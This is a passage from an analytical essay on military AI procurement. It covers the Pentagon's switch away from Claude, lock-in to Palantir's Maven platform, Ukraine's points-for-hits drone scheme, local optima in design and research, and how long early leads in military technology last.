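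The tests with 25 power users could have helped to settle this, but they measured users' preferences rather than the models' accuracy. The users had also formed their habits on Claude, which would tend to make its rivals look worse than they were. A better trial would have scored the answers for accuracy and included people who had used none of the models before.

On the definition used here, the Pentagon was not locked in to Claude, because it was willing to bear the cost of switching and did switch. Individual offices came closer to lock-in, since many of their staff thought the switch wasteful and would have stayed with Claude given the choice. Hegseth could overrule them, which is the advantage of having a single buyer. But he would presumably have given the same order even if every rival model had been worse, so the speed of the switch shows only that the department could bear the cost,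 not whether switching was worth it.

Private contractors seem to have had less trouble switching. Within about a week of the ban, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A young company has fewer workflows to rebuild and could lose its main customer by waiting.

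Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. A lead that short is marginal, and a department that can switch models easily risks little by choosing the wrong one. Contracts with several suppliers are one way to make switching easier. Sankar said that by October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can run on its own computers.

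### From image recognition to a platform

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. Google supplied some of the image recognition until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir became the main supplier of the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the project. Image recognition is now one of the system's many functions, and officers also use it to propose and approve strikes.

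Maven's funding grew along with its functions. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set about making Maven a programme of record, which gives a project its own budget line and managers. Congress can still cancel a programme of record, but unlike an experiment, it continues unless someone makes the case for ending it.

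The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*). By comparison, the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were together worth at most $800 million. In September, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

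Palantir has also been gaining other military work. In a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", signed on 4 August, Feinberg told officials to provide up to 243.9 million dollars for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways of funding them until the end of 2028. The only work he described was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, though people sometimes treat the money as more funding for Maven. He did not name the products or say which budgets would pay for them. Two sources told Vincent that Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that places private-sector executives inside military procurement, influenced the instruction.

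*Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) points out that Deputy Secretary Feinberg's memo omits the justifications officials must normally provide when they award work without competition. A department official replied that such memos are routine and not exclusive to any one supplier, but declined to name another company that had received one through the same programme. The memo is a short planning document rather than a contract, and the justifications may follow. Still, Feinberg named the supplier before anyone had publicly said what it would supply, which makes it harder for a rival to offer something better.

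### Why a platform is harder to replace

Nobody ordered the Pentagon to remove Maven, so the events of 2026 don't show that models are replaceable and platforms are not. If Hegseth had given Palantir six months to leave, the department might have managed to replace Maven. The claim that this would have been harder than replacing a model is an inference from how such platforms work.

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher. Image software marks it, and the platform stores a record with its position, the time, the type of object and a confidence score. Analysts link the record to others, such as those for the unit that owns the launcher, the buildings beside it and the weapons within range. A saved workflow then sends the record to an officer for approval and on to the crew that will fire. To move all this to another platform, engineers have to translate each field in each record, and the same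 field may mean different things on the two platforms. A confidence score of 0.8 might mean on one platform that the software is right four times in five, but be an uncalibrated number on the other. An officer who did not know this would trust the wrong detections. Somebody has to find and test such differences before anyone plans a strike with the new system.

Workflows are harder to move than records because they often have no common format. Staff have to rebuild them by hand and check that every approval step is still there. Training adds to the cost because courses and exercises teach particular screens and procedures, and officers who move between commands expect to find the same ones. Accreditation adds more because officials have to approve the new platform on each classified network and its connections to each data source. The old platform must keep running in the meantime, so the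 department pays for both.

A language model has far fewer connections. It takes in text and returns text, so engineers can often send the same request to a different model through a small piece of connecting software. They still need to rewrite and retest the prompts, the standing instructions for each task, because models respond differently to the same wording. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. But Palantir could do that work in one place for all of Maven's users, who kept their data, accounts and approval steps.

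The features that make a platform hard to leave can also make it useful. If every system in a headquarters has to exchange data with every other, k systems need k(k − 1)/2 links, so six systems need 15 links and ten need 45. If one platform replaces them, staff no longer have to maintain those links or retype a position from one screen into another. This benefit grows with the number of systems replaced. But the platform also becomes harder to leave, because all the work those systems did now depends on a single company's data formats.

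Palantir's response to the dispute may strengthen this effect. In *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Sankar said the company had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely. He had earlier said that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Easy switching helps the customer, because no AI company can hold up its work by withdrawing a model or restricting its use. It also removes a reason to leave Palantir, since an officer who dislikes the model in Maven can now pick another without changing platforms. The switching software is Palantir's, so reducing lock-in to any one model can increase lock-in to the platform.

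GenAI.mil may soon show how much an early lead matters when switching takes almost no effort. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. Gemini was the only major model there for more than eight months, until ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Users can now choose among the three without a new account or security review. If most stay with Gemini even for tasks where it does worse, habit is probably the reason. If they choose models according to the task, Gemini's early lead mattered little. The department could publish each model's share of use, which would be a better test than opinions of the models.

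### Did Maven win on merit?

Supporters of Maven can reply that the military kept it because it works. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even a tenth of that saving would give a commander good reason to want the software. But Sankar was comparing AI-assisted planning with the old manual method, so his figures support having some platform of this kind. They do not show whether Maven is better than a modern rival or whether the faster plans were as accurate.

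The older systems that Maven replaced were at least real alternatives. Users may have given them up because Maven was better or because senior officials wanted a single system, and the AI chief's loose count does not distinguish between these explanations. NATO's decision to buy a version of Maven in 2025 is better evidence of Maven's merit, because NATO's headquarters had few Maven workflows of its own to protect. But compatibility with American forces was a reason to buy Maven whatever its quality, which is an example of increasing returns.

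A simple calculation shows why it is hard to tell merit from lock-in by watching what the Pentagon buys. Let m be the extra value that the best rival platform would bring over its years of service, and let s be the full cost of switching to it. There are three possibilities:

- If m is zero or less, no rival is better, and Maven has won on merit.
- If m is positive but smaller than s, a rival is better but not by enough to justify the move. Staying with Maven is sensible, though the Pentagon might have done better to choose the rival at the start.
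- If m is larger than s, the department as a whole would gain by switching. It may still stay if no single office will pay s. This is harmful lock-in.

In all three cases, the department renews its contract and the number of users keeps rising. Contract values and user counts, the figures most often quoted for Maven, therefore cannot show which case applies. To find out, the department would have to estimate m and s separately.

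The department could estimate m by having officers new to both platforms do the same planning task on each, with the same data and equal training. Officers who have spent years on Maven would do better on it at first even if the rival were superior, so their results would reflect both m and s. The scoring should cover errors as well as speed. To estimate s, the department could move one headquarters' records and workflows to another system and record the time, money and failures involved. The move would also show whether Palantir can hand over the data in a form that others can use.

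Prices would provide further evidence. If a supplier can raise its price each year for much the same product without losing customers, those customers probably face high switching costs. If its price falls while the product improves, lock-in is doing little harm for now. Outsiders cannot check this for Maven because much of Palantir's pricing information is reportedly classified, but the Pentagon's auditors could. Open bidding would help most where staff have not yet built many workflows. Munitions production may be one such area, and the department would learn more from inviting bids there than for Maven, which has been in use for years.

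The public evidence does not show that Maven was a mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. Nobody has identified another platform that was known to be better, would have worked on the military's networks and was worth the cost of moving. It is equally hard to show that Maven is the best platform available, because little of its growth has come through open comparison. If the six to ten systems it replaced lose their engineers and funding, comparing them with Maven will become more expensive, and Maven may be the only system left to test in a future trial.

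## Local optimisation: how steady improvement can miss a better approach

An organisation can keep using an inferior method for years without being locked in. It may well be able to afford a better one, but it will never find it if it only compares its current method with slight variations. When no slight variation is an improvement, the method is a local optimum. Money for switching helps a buyer who is locked in and already knows what to switch to, but an organisation at a local optimum first has to consider methods that differ more from its own.

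Local optima arise when the features of a design depend on one another. Suppose an army builds attack drones with a short-range airframe and a direct radio link, and assigns their crews to targets at the front. It could instead fit a long-range airframe, relay the radio signal through a second drone, or assign the crews to supply trucks far behind the front. The table gives invented scores for the eight possible combinations of these choices.

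| Airframe | Radio link | Targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | Direct | Front line | 60 |
| Long-range | Direct | Front line | 50 |
| Short-range | Relay | Front line | 50 |
| Short-range | Direct | Supply trucks | 30 |
| Long-range | Relay | Front line | 45 |
| Long-range | Direct | Supply trucks | 35 |
| Short-range | Relay | Supply trucks | 35 |
| Long-range | Relay | Supply trucks | 90 |

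Starting from a score of 60, each change made alone lowers the score. The long-range drone is heavier and loses its signal before it can use the extra range. The relay costs more and adds nothing at short distances, and crews with short-range drones cannot reach the supply trucks. Any two changes together also lower the score, but all three together raise it to 90. An engineer who tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 60, even if the new parts are free.

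The biologist Stuart Kauffman built a general version of this problem, called the NK model. N is the number of features, and K is the number of other features that affect how much each one contributes to the design's score. A computer draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1 and averages them to score each combination. If K is zero, the features are independent, and an engineer who improves them one at a time will reach the best design. If K is at its maximum, N − 1, changing any feature alters every contribution, so each of the 2^N combinations has its own unrelated score. Each combination has N neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and the chance that it scores higher than all of them is 1/(N + 1), so there are on average 2^N/(N + 1) local optima. With three features, the average is two local optima, the same number as in the drone example (60 and 90). With ten features,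 it is about 93.

Daniel Levinthal's 1997 paper *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* applied the model to organisations. The landscape is a map on which each combination is a place and its score is the height of the ground. Levinthal found that a firm's starting point has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the firm finds. Suppose a designer's drones already have the long-range airframe and the relay, but the crews still attack the front line. This combination scores 45, and all three possible changes improve it. One leads to 90 and the other two lead back to 60, so a designer who takes the first improvement they find has a one in three chance of reaching the better design, while a designer who starts at 60 has no chance. An early choice can therefore decide the outcome even without increasing returns or switching costs.

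Random scores make the problem look harder than it often is. An engineer who understands radio would see that a long-range airframe needs a relay, and would test the two together. The model fits better where nobody understands how the features interact, or where no one person can change them all. If a procurement office buys the airframes, a signals branch runs the radios and commanders choose the targets, each can truthfully report that changing its own part alone would make the system worse.

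In 1991 the organisation theorist James March distinguished exploitation, which means improving at what one already does, from exploration, which means trying things that may not work. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their results tend to drift towards it. In 1988 Barbara Levitt and March had described one consequence, the competency trap, in which people who get good results from an inferior method practise it more and never practise the better one for long enough to discover that it is better. Suppose a crew scores 60 with a familiar tactic, while a new one would score 40 for the first ten flights and 80 after that. If the crew tries the new tactic only three times, it will reasonably reject it, because it will have seen only scores of 40.

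### Points for confirmed hits

Since 2024 the Ukrainian government has given drone units points for the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Units spend the points in the online market of Brave1, a government military technology agency. The market sells attack drones that a pilot steers by camera, heavy bombers, ground robots and jamming equipment. In less than a year, more than 400 units ordered 33 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment, including over 500,000 drones ordered with points, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

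The full list of point values is secret, but officials have disclosed some. Destroying a tank earns 40 points and immobilising one earns 20, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*. A rocket launcher was worth up to 50 in July 2025, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, and up to 70 by October, according to *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025). The value of an infantryman has changed the most, rising from two points to six by April 2025 and later doubling to 12. An enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman.

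The early point values drew some crews to the wrong targets. NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that some teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close, until the General Staff intervened. If a destroyed tank was worth 40 points throughout, a crew at first had to hit 21 infantrymen, at two points each, to outscore one tank, and now needs to hit only four. (NV gives the original value of an infantryman as three points.)

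Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, said that the increase from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in one month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. The increase probably had some effect, but it can't be measured as precisely as his figure suggests. Tripling the reward also gave units more reason to film and report hits, and Russia was changing its tactics at the time. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front and come to rely on small groups of infantry. Better evidence that the points influenced units comes from *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, which reports that some infantry units set up drone teams in order to earn them.

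By a rough calculation, about half of the points units now earn come from killing or disabling soldiers. Ukraine says its drones killed or disabled more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026, which at 12 points each comes to about 422,000 points. According to Petrov, units earned 914,101 points in May. The estimate assumes that the two months were similar.

Strikes further behind the front were harder to score. A member of a drone regiment told NV that crews flew ten or fifteen kilometres into the Russian rear, but that strikes they could not confirm did not count. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that by the winter and spring of 2025 Russian forces were systematically using small drones against Ukrainian supply routes, and thinks this probably helped the advances that followed. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told The Washington Post that killing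 infantry would not be enough for Ukraine to win, and considered strikes deeper behind the front more important.

A Ukrainian crew that earned its next drones through confirmed hits had good reason to stay close to the front. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* reports that Fedorov called the scheme a "self-reinforcing cycle", because units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill infantry with. By the same logic, a unit that spends a month on something unproven gets fewer drones the month after. This doesn't prove that the points held Ukraine back, since other Ukrainian forces were already attacking distant targets.

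Officials have since changed the rewards. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* describes a plan for 2026 to base points on the distance of the hit, about a year after Russia began targeting supply routes. By June, according to an analyst in *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), units that had concentrated on whatever was in front of them were going after barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres away. Officials who could see more of the war than any one crew brought about this improvement by changing what counted as success; the crews had not reached it through their own small steps.

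Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also begun to reward exploration directly, with a points multiplier for innovative uses of drones (*Updated e-Points system*). The multiplier should help with ideas that nearly work already, but much less with riskier ones. Suppose a familiar tactic succeeds on half of all flights and a new one on a tenth. A crew using the new tactic would need a multiplier of five to earn as many points per flight, and would still get nothing for a failed attempt, even if the rest of the army learned something from it.

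Brave1 studies the highest-scoring units for good practice and picks out low scorers for improvement. This should spread useful methods quickly, but it also makes the units more alike. If four hundred units all copy the leader, together they try few approaches that the leader isn't already trying.

### Designs for one front

The drones change quickly as well. Estimates of how long a new drone or jammer keeps its advantage in Ukraine usually run from a few weeks to a few months. The 3rd Assault Brigade, the first to order through the new market, had its drones at the front within six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, although officials had good reason to make the first delivery go well. A design that changes every six weeks goes through eight or nine versions in a year, while many peacetime programmes would still be settling their requirements.

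Each new version improves the drone for this war. The contested strip along the front is now 18 to 24 miles wide, the lines move slowly, and both sides jam radio signals heavily. Designers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with some that can finish an attack without an operator. A small drone that can cross that strip would still fall far short of the roughly 80 miles needed to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point. Longer range needs a larger battery or an engine, which changes the weight, the launch method and the price, so a series of small changes to the existing design may not be enough.

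Ukraine also builds long-range and naval drones, so its experience is varied. Some of what it has learned would be useful anywhere, such as how to resist jamming, train pilots and get complaints from the front to factories quickly. If another country's defence ministry buys the finished drone, it gets a design made for Ukraine's needs. It might do better to copy the arrangements that let Ukrainian firms redesign the drone so often.

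In Levinthal's model in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, organisations whose parts depend heavily on one another often fail when conditions change, while loosely connected ones can adapt piece by piece. The same probably holds for drones. If the radio, camera and battery use standard connections, an engineer can replace the radio for a new theatre and keep the rest.

### Is combat a better test?

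Local search may work better in war than in peacetime procurement. In peacetime an office can defend a poor design for years, because it has only exercises to go by. At the front, a drone that cannot get through jamming fails the same day, on video, and its crew will not want another. An essay that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished puts it this way: innovation is very difficult in peacetime, while war teaches armies quickly how to use new technology. (It adds that the teacher is too often the enemy.)

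Having more teams search also makes it more likely that one finds the better approach. In the example with three features, a designer who started at 45 had a one in three chance of reaching 90. If ten teams start there and search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98 percent, and the others can then copy it. The enemy also keeps changing which approaches work. Once Russia had moved its tanks back, Ukrainian crews who had become expert at hunting them had to find something else to do.

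War can produce new approaches as well as small improvements. Early in the war with Russia, Ukrainian units collected donations, bought consumer drones and adapted them to carry explosives. No procurement office would have arrived at this approach by improving an existing missile. Shortages meant that the units had less to lose by trying something unusual.

The case for war as a test is stronger for finished designs than for half-built ones, because a harsher test is more likely to eliminate a team before it can finish. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) used the NK model to simulate firms that were improving while competition removed the weaker ones. A firm's chance of survival depended on the ratio of its current performance to the best firm's, raised to a power that represented the harshness of competition. In the drone example, a team halfway to the better design might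 score 35 while its rivals score 60. The team's chance of surviving is 58 percent with a power of 1, but about 7 percent with a power of 5.

The simulations showed that how firms searched affected how often competition eliminated those that would have performed better in the long run. Current results predicted future performance fairly well when performance rose steadily, but poorly when it dipped or improvement came late. In those cases, a group of firms with worse long-run performance could come to dominate the survivors because its progress was steadier. Levinthal and Posen modelled companies competing in a market. An army can choose to protect a promising project from such competition, but this is hardest when troops at the front need every drone immediately.

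Combat should be a very good way to choose between two radios, but a much worse way to judge an approach that needs a year's work before it produces results. Slow effects are also hard to judge. A crew sees a soldier fall within seconds, but if Russia does not launch an attack because its fuel never arrived, there is no footage of the effect.

The ten teams' chances of finding the better design also depend on where they start. If all ten start at 60, none of them finds it, and adding more teams at 60 or increasing pressure from the enemy would not help.

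### The direction of AI research

Most of the AI that armed forces buy comes from civilian research, which may be too narrow for reasons unrelated to military demand. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because suitable machines happen to exist, and not purely on merit. The main example is deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in data. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) recounts that many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but nobody could use them at scale until the 2010s. By then there was far more data, and researchers could use graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Deep learning's success attracted investment, which paid for more data and more suitable computers and so widened its advantage.

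In "A Narrowing of AI Research?", Klinger and colleagues sorted the AI papers in a large public archive by topic and calculated how evenly the work was spread. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Work involving companies covered a narrower range than academic work, had more influence, and concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing. These findings are weaker than the title might suggest, since stagnation is not decline, and a young field may sensibly concentrate on what works.

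Since then, large language models, a form of deep learning, have come to dominate the field. All four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 make them. The models have kept improving very quickly and have overcome many of the weaknesses that critics expected to hold deep learning back. This counts against calling them a local optimum, because small changes no longer help at a local optimum, and small changes are still improving these models.

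Foreclosure is a more serious worry, because each year of success draws students, money and chip designs away from other approaches. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even though everyone would gain from keeping an alternative alive. Unlike the engineer at 60, these researchers already know that the alternative exists, so they need a reason to work on it more than they need to look further.

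Tests can reinforce the pattern. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) warns that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and the models that do well on them can strengthen each other. Researchers build models that score well, then choose new tests that suit those models. Ukraine's points system carries a similar risk, but a ministry can revise the points by order, whereas no one is in charge of the benchmarks.

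Deep learning shows that a neglected approach can prove valuable. In a 2017 article that Klinger and colleagues quote, the writer Somers said its central algorithm was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything", but a few people kept working on it. Armed forces have particular reason to care whether anyone is working on neglected approaches now, because some of their problems are unusual. A small drone carries little computing power, pictures of a new enemy vehicle may be scarce, and the enemy will try to fool the software. Companies that sell chatbots and advertising have less need to solve all these problems at once.

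### Fitting AI into existing forces

Defence planners may also search too close to what they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) complained that most thinking about military AI was "incremental in nature". They said planners assumed that armed forces would remain much like today's, doing much the same things, and looked for ways to embed AI in them. Their table combined three levels of AI, from narrow to superhuman, with four levels of defence, from the fighting forces to society as a whole. Nearly all the existing literature fell into one of the twelve cells, narrow AI for the fighting forces.

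Their alternative was to put more effort into preventing conflict, which they compared to preventing fires. Modern cities rarely burn down, partly because fire engines have improved but more because of building codes. One of their examples was a project by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which placed advertisements beside searches that potential Islamic State recruits were likely to make. In about two months, the advertisements drew more than 300,000 people to videos arguing against the group. This figure doesn't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

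De Spiegeleire and colleagues were right that planners had looked at only a small part of the range, but did not show that the rest of it held anything better. They acknowledged that they were neither technical specialists nor military professionals. Gains within the existing approach can also be large. If Palantir's account is accurate, Maven cut the work of planning strikes about a thousandfold without changing what the planners were trying to do. A ministry that can get improvements of that size from familiar tasks will find it hard to justify funding an untested idea.

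The habit seems to have lasted. Black's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) still describes the typical discussion as focused on tactical applications, autonomous weapons and targeting. Part of the reason is probably organisational. De Spiegeleire and colleagues pointed out that expensive existing programmes have powerful supporters, whereas a new option may have nobody inside the ministry to argue for it. A drone branch will ask for a better drone, but an idea that would make several branches less important needs a sponsor above them.

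## How long an early lead in military AI lasts

An early lead matters little if rivals can close it before it affects a war. How soon they can close it depends on the kind of lead. A country leads in invention if it is the first to work out how to build a technology, and in fielding if its units are the first to have it and know how to operate it. It leads in military effect if it wins more battles or loses fewer people because of the technology.

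The country that invents a military technology may not be the one that benefits most from it, as the history of the aircraft carrier shows. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, so they gained most of the military benefit. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this history to warn the United States. He adds that in 1940 Germany and its opponents in France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and that Germany's edge came from how it combined them.

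A country can also lose its lead between invention and fielding. Its lead in fielded models equals its laboratories' lead, plus the time its rival's armed forces take to bring a new model into service, minus the time its own take. If its laboratories are seven months ahead but its military needs ten months for approval and training, it has no lead in fielding over a rival that needs three. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that the Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it reached GenAI.mil, which suggests that this deadline will be difficult to meet.

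### What makes a lead last or fade

A force that uses a system in operations collects data that its rivals lack, such as recordings of how a drone behaves under enemy jamming. Its staff and suppliers gain experience with the system. Allies buy compatible equipment, as NATO did with Maven, and then have their own reasons to keep it. These are all forms of increasing returns, but some are stronger than others.

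The economist Gross points out in *Comment on Scharre* that data usually helps only with the kind of task it came from. Pictures of Russian armour in Ukrainian fields would do little to help software find ships in the Pacific. Trained people can leave. Dotterrer, who was among the first officers in the US Army's AI Scholars programme, reports that members of that first group do worse in promotion than the rest of the force. A strong industrial base is harder to lose, but the country that has it may not be the early leader. Germany had the most advanced military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States had it by the end. Gross attributes the change to the scientists, skilled workers and factories that the Americans could already draw on.

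One argument that early leads will be short is that AI is easy to copy. Researchers publish many of their methods, and the chips are sold commercially, though export controls restrict some of them. By contrast, the physics of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one because enriched uranium is hard to get. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. Companies also release open-weight models deliberately, which saves a follower most of the cost of development.

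Espionage may help followers more than it did in the nuclear age. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium. A country that stole an AI model's files could run the model at once on suitable computers. Followers can also learn from the leader's mistakes without repeating them. Defence ministries that watched the Pentagon rebuild its workflows after dropping Claude now know to plan for several suppliers from the start.

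### Commercial origins

In 2018 Horowitz argued that AI's commercial origins would probably shorten military leads. Under his adoption capacity theory, an innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and armed forces don't have to reorganise much to use it. A technology with only military uses tends to spread slowly, because it is expensive and complex and civilian firms have no reason to copy it. Stealth aircraft are an extreme example. If there is a civilian market, companies sell the technology abroad and competitors imitate it for profit. Nineteenth-century railways let armies concentrate troops much faster, but merchants wanted railways too, so many countries built dense networks and no army gained a lasting advantage.

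Software that labels holiday photographs does much the same job as software that labels drone video. Horowitz therefore expected that if civilian firms kept making the advances, many countries would acquire military versions and leads in quality would be hard to keep. Armed forces might then compete more on numbers and on how they use the technology.

But he also wrote that an early leader could keep its advantage if the most important military uses of AI had no civilian counterpart. His example was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Early leaders would also benefit if the necessary computing power became too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries.

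By 2026 both of Horowitz's scenarios had come partly true. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, but Horowitz noted that running a trained model takes much less, and open-weight releases let countries use models they could not have trained themselves. The cost of computing therefore does more to protect a country's lead in inventing models than its lead in fielding them. Targeting platforms are closer to his exception. A foreign army can download a language model in an afternoon, but it would need years to build the data connections and approval steps that surround the model in Maven.

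### The example of electricity

Ding and Dafoe reached a different conclusion in *Engines of power* (2023) by studying how armed forces adopted electricity. They treat electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other equipment to reach their full value. They argue that such technologies favour armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry, and that the benefits are broad and arrive late.

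Early predictions about electricity in war were mostly about weapons. One, published in 1896, was that electric rays would revolutionise war. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Electricity also made factories more productive, and in the Second World War American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

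The armed forces depended on civilians for much of this. In the years before 1914, a skilled American electrician could make about 100 dollars a month in a civilian job, two and a half times what the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants. The Army had built its coastal defences around direct current, but civilian industry moved to alternating current, and the Army eventually followed because of the cost of keeping a separate system.

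Russia is Ding and Dafoe's main evidence that an early lead is not enough. Its forces had advanced electric mines by the 1870s and pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. But Russia had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. At Tannenberg in 1914 one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry and used radio and electric fire control effectively in the same war.

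Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might by itself explain the difference. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia did much better with submarines than with electricity. One class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with fifteen for British submarines in that sea. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness was probably not the main reason for Russia's failure with electricity.

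The comparison is useful but does not rule out poverty as an explanation. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war, which a small group of specialists could run. Equipping an army of millions with telephones and trained signallers costs far more, so a poor country could do well with submarines and badly with telephones even if its electrical industry were no weaker than the rest of its economy. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case has limits.

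Horowitz was mostly concerned with who can get a technology, and Ding and Dafoe with who can use it throughout a force. Tsarist Russia could buy a dynamo, just as almost any army today can download a language model. If AI followed electricity's timetable, it would not reach its full military effect until around the 2050s, though it will probably get there sooner. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that the wait for such benefits has shortened over time, and GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon within months. But giving someone an account is much easier than reorganising a headquarters, and the Navy spent most of its fifteen years with radio on organisational problems.

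### HMS *Dreadnought*

A leader may also have more to lose from a new technology than its rivals. The battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier British battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. According to Ding and Dafoe, the crucial advance in ships of this type was centrally controlled long-range fire, which depended on electrical communications and range finders.

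Britain had roughly twice as many older battleships as Germany, and *Dreadnought* made all of them second-rate. Germany could now challenge Britain by concentrating on the new type, in which Britain led by one ship to none, instead of matching a fleet that had taken decades to build. Germany began its first dreadnought in 1907 and had it in service in 1909, so Britain's lead in fielding the new type lasted about three years. By August 1914 Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany about 15, a ratio of four to three, compared with two to one for the older ships.

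Building *Dreadnought* was not necessarily a mistake. The US Congress had authorised two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns in 1905, and Japan had planned one. If Britain had waited, another navy would have had the first such ship, and Britain's older ships would have lost their value anyway. Waiting would have helped Britain only if everyone else had waited too. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for its larger ships, which took until 1914. After 1909, Britain stayed ahead mainly because it could build more ships, since its rivals had the design by then too. Even so, only half of the British battle fleet had central control of its guns by 1914.

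The United States is in a similar position with its expensive aircraft and warships. Software that helps an existing fighter find targets makes the fighter more valuable, but large numbers of cheap drones could make the fighter easier to shoot down. Horowitz noted that the US Navy chose a drone that refuels crewed aircraft over an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could land itself on a carrier. Gross argues more generally that a dominant military has less incentive to overturn its own way of fighting. A rival with fewer carriers would give up less by trying a new way of fighting.

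### The United States and China in 2026

Three organisations regularly measure how far the best freely available or Chinese models trail the leaders. One is CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (CAISI, 2026). Another is Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. The third, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), concentrates on cyber skills, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives its results.

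| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, general ability, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills, 2026 | AISI, in Clark | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

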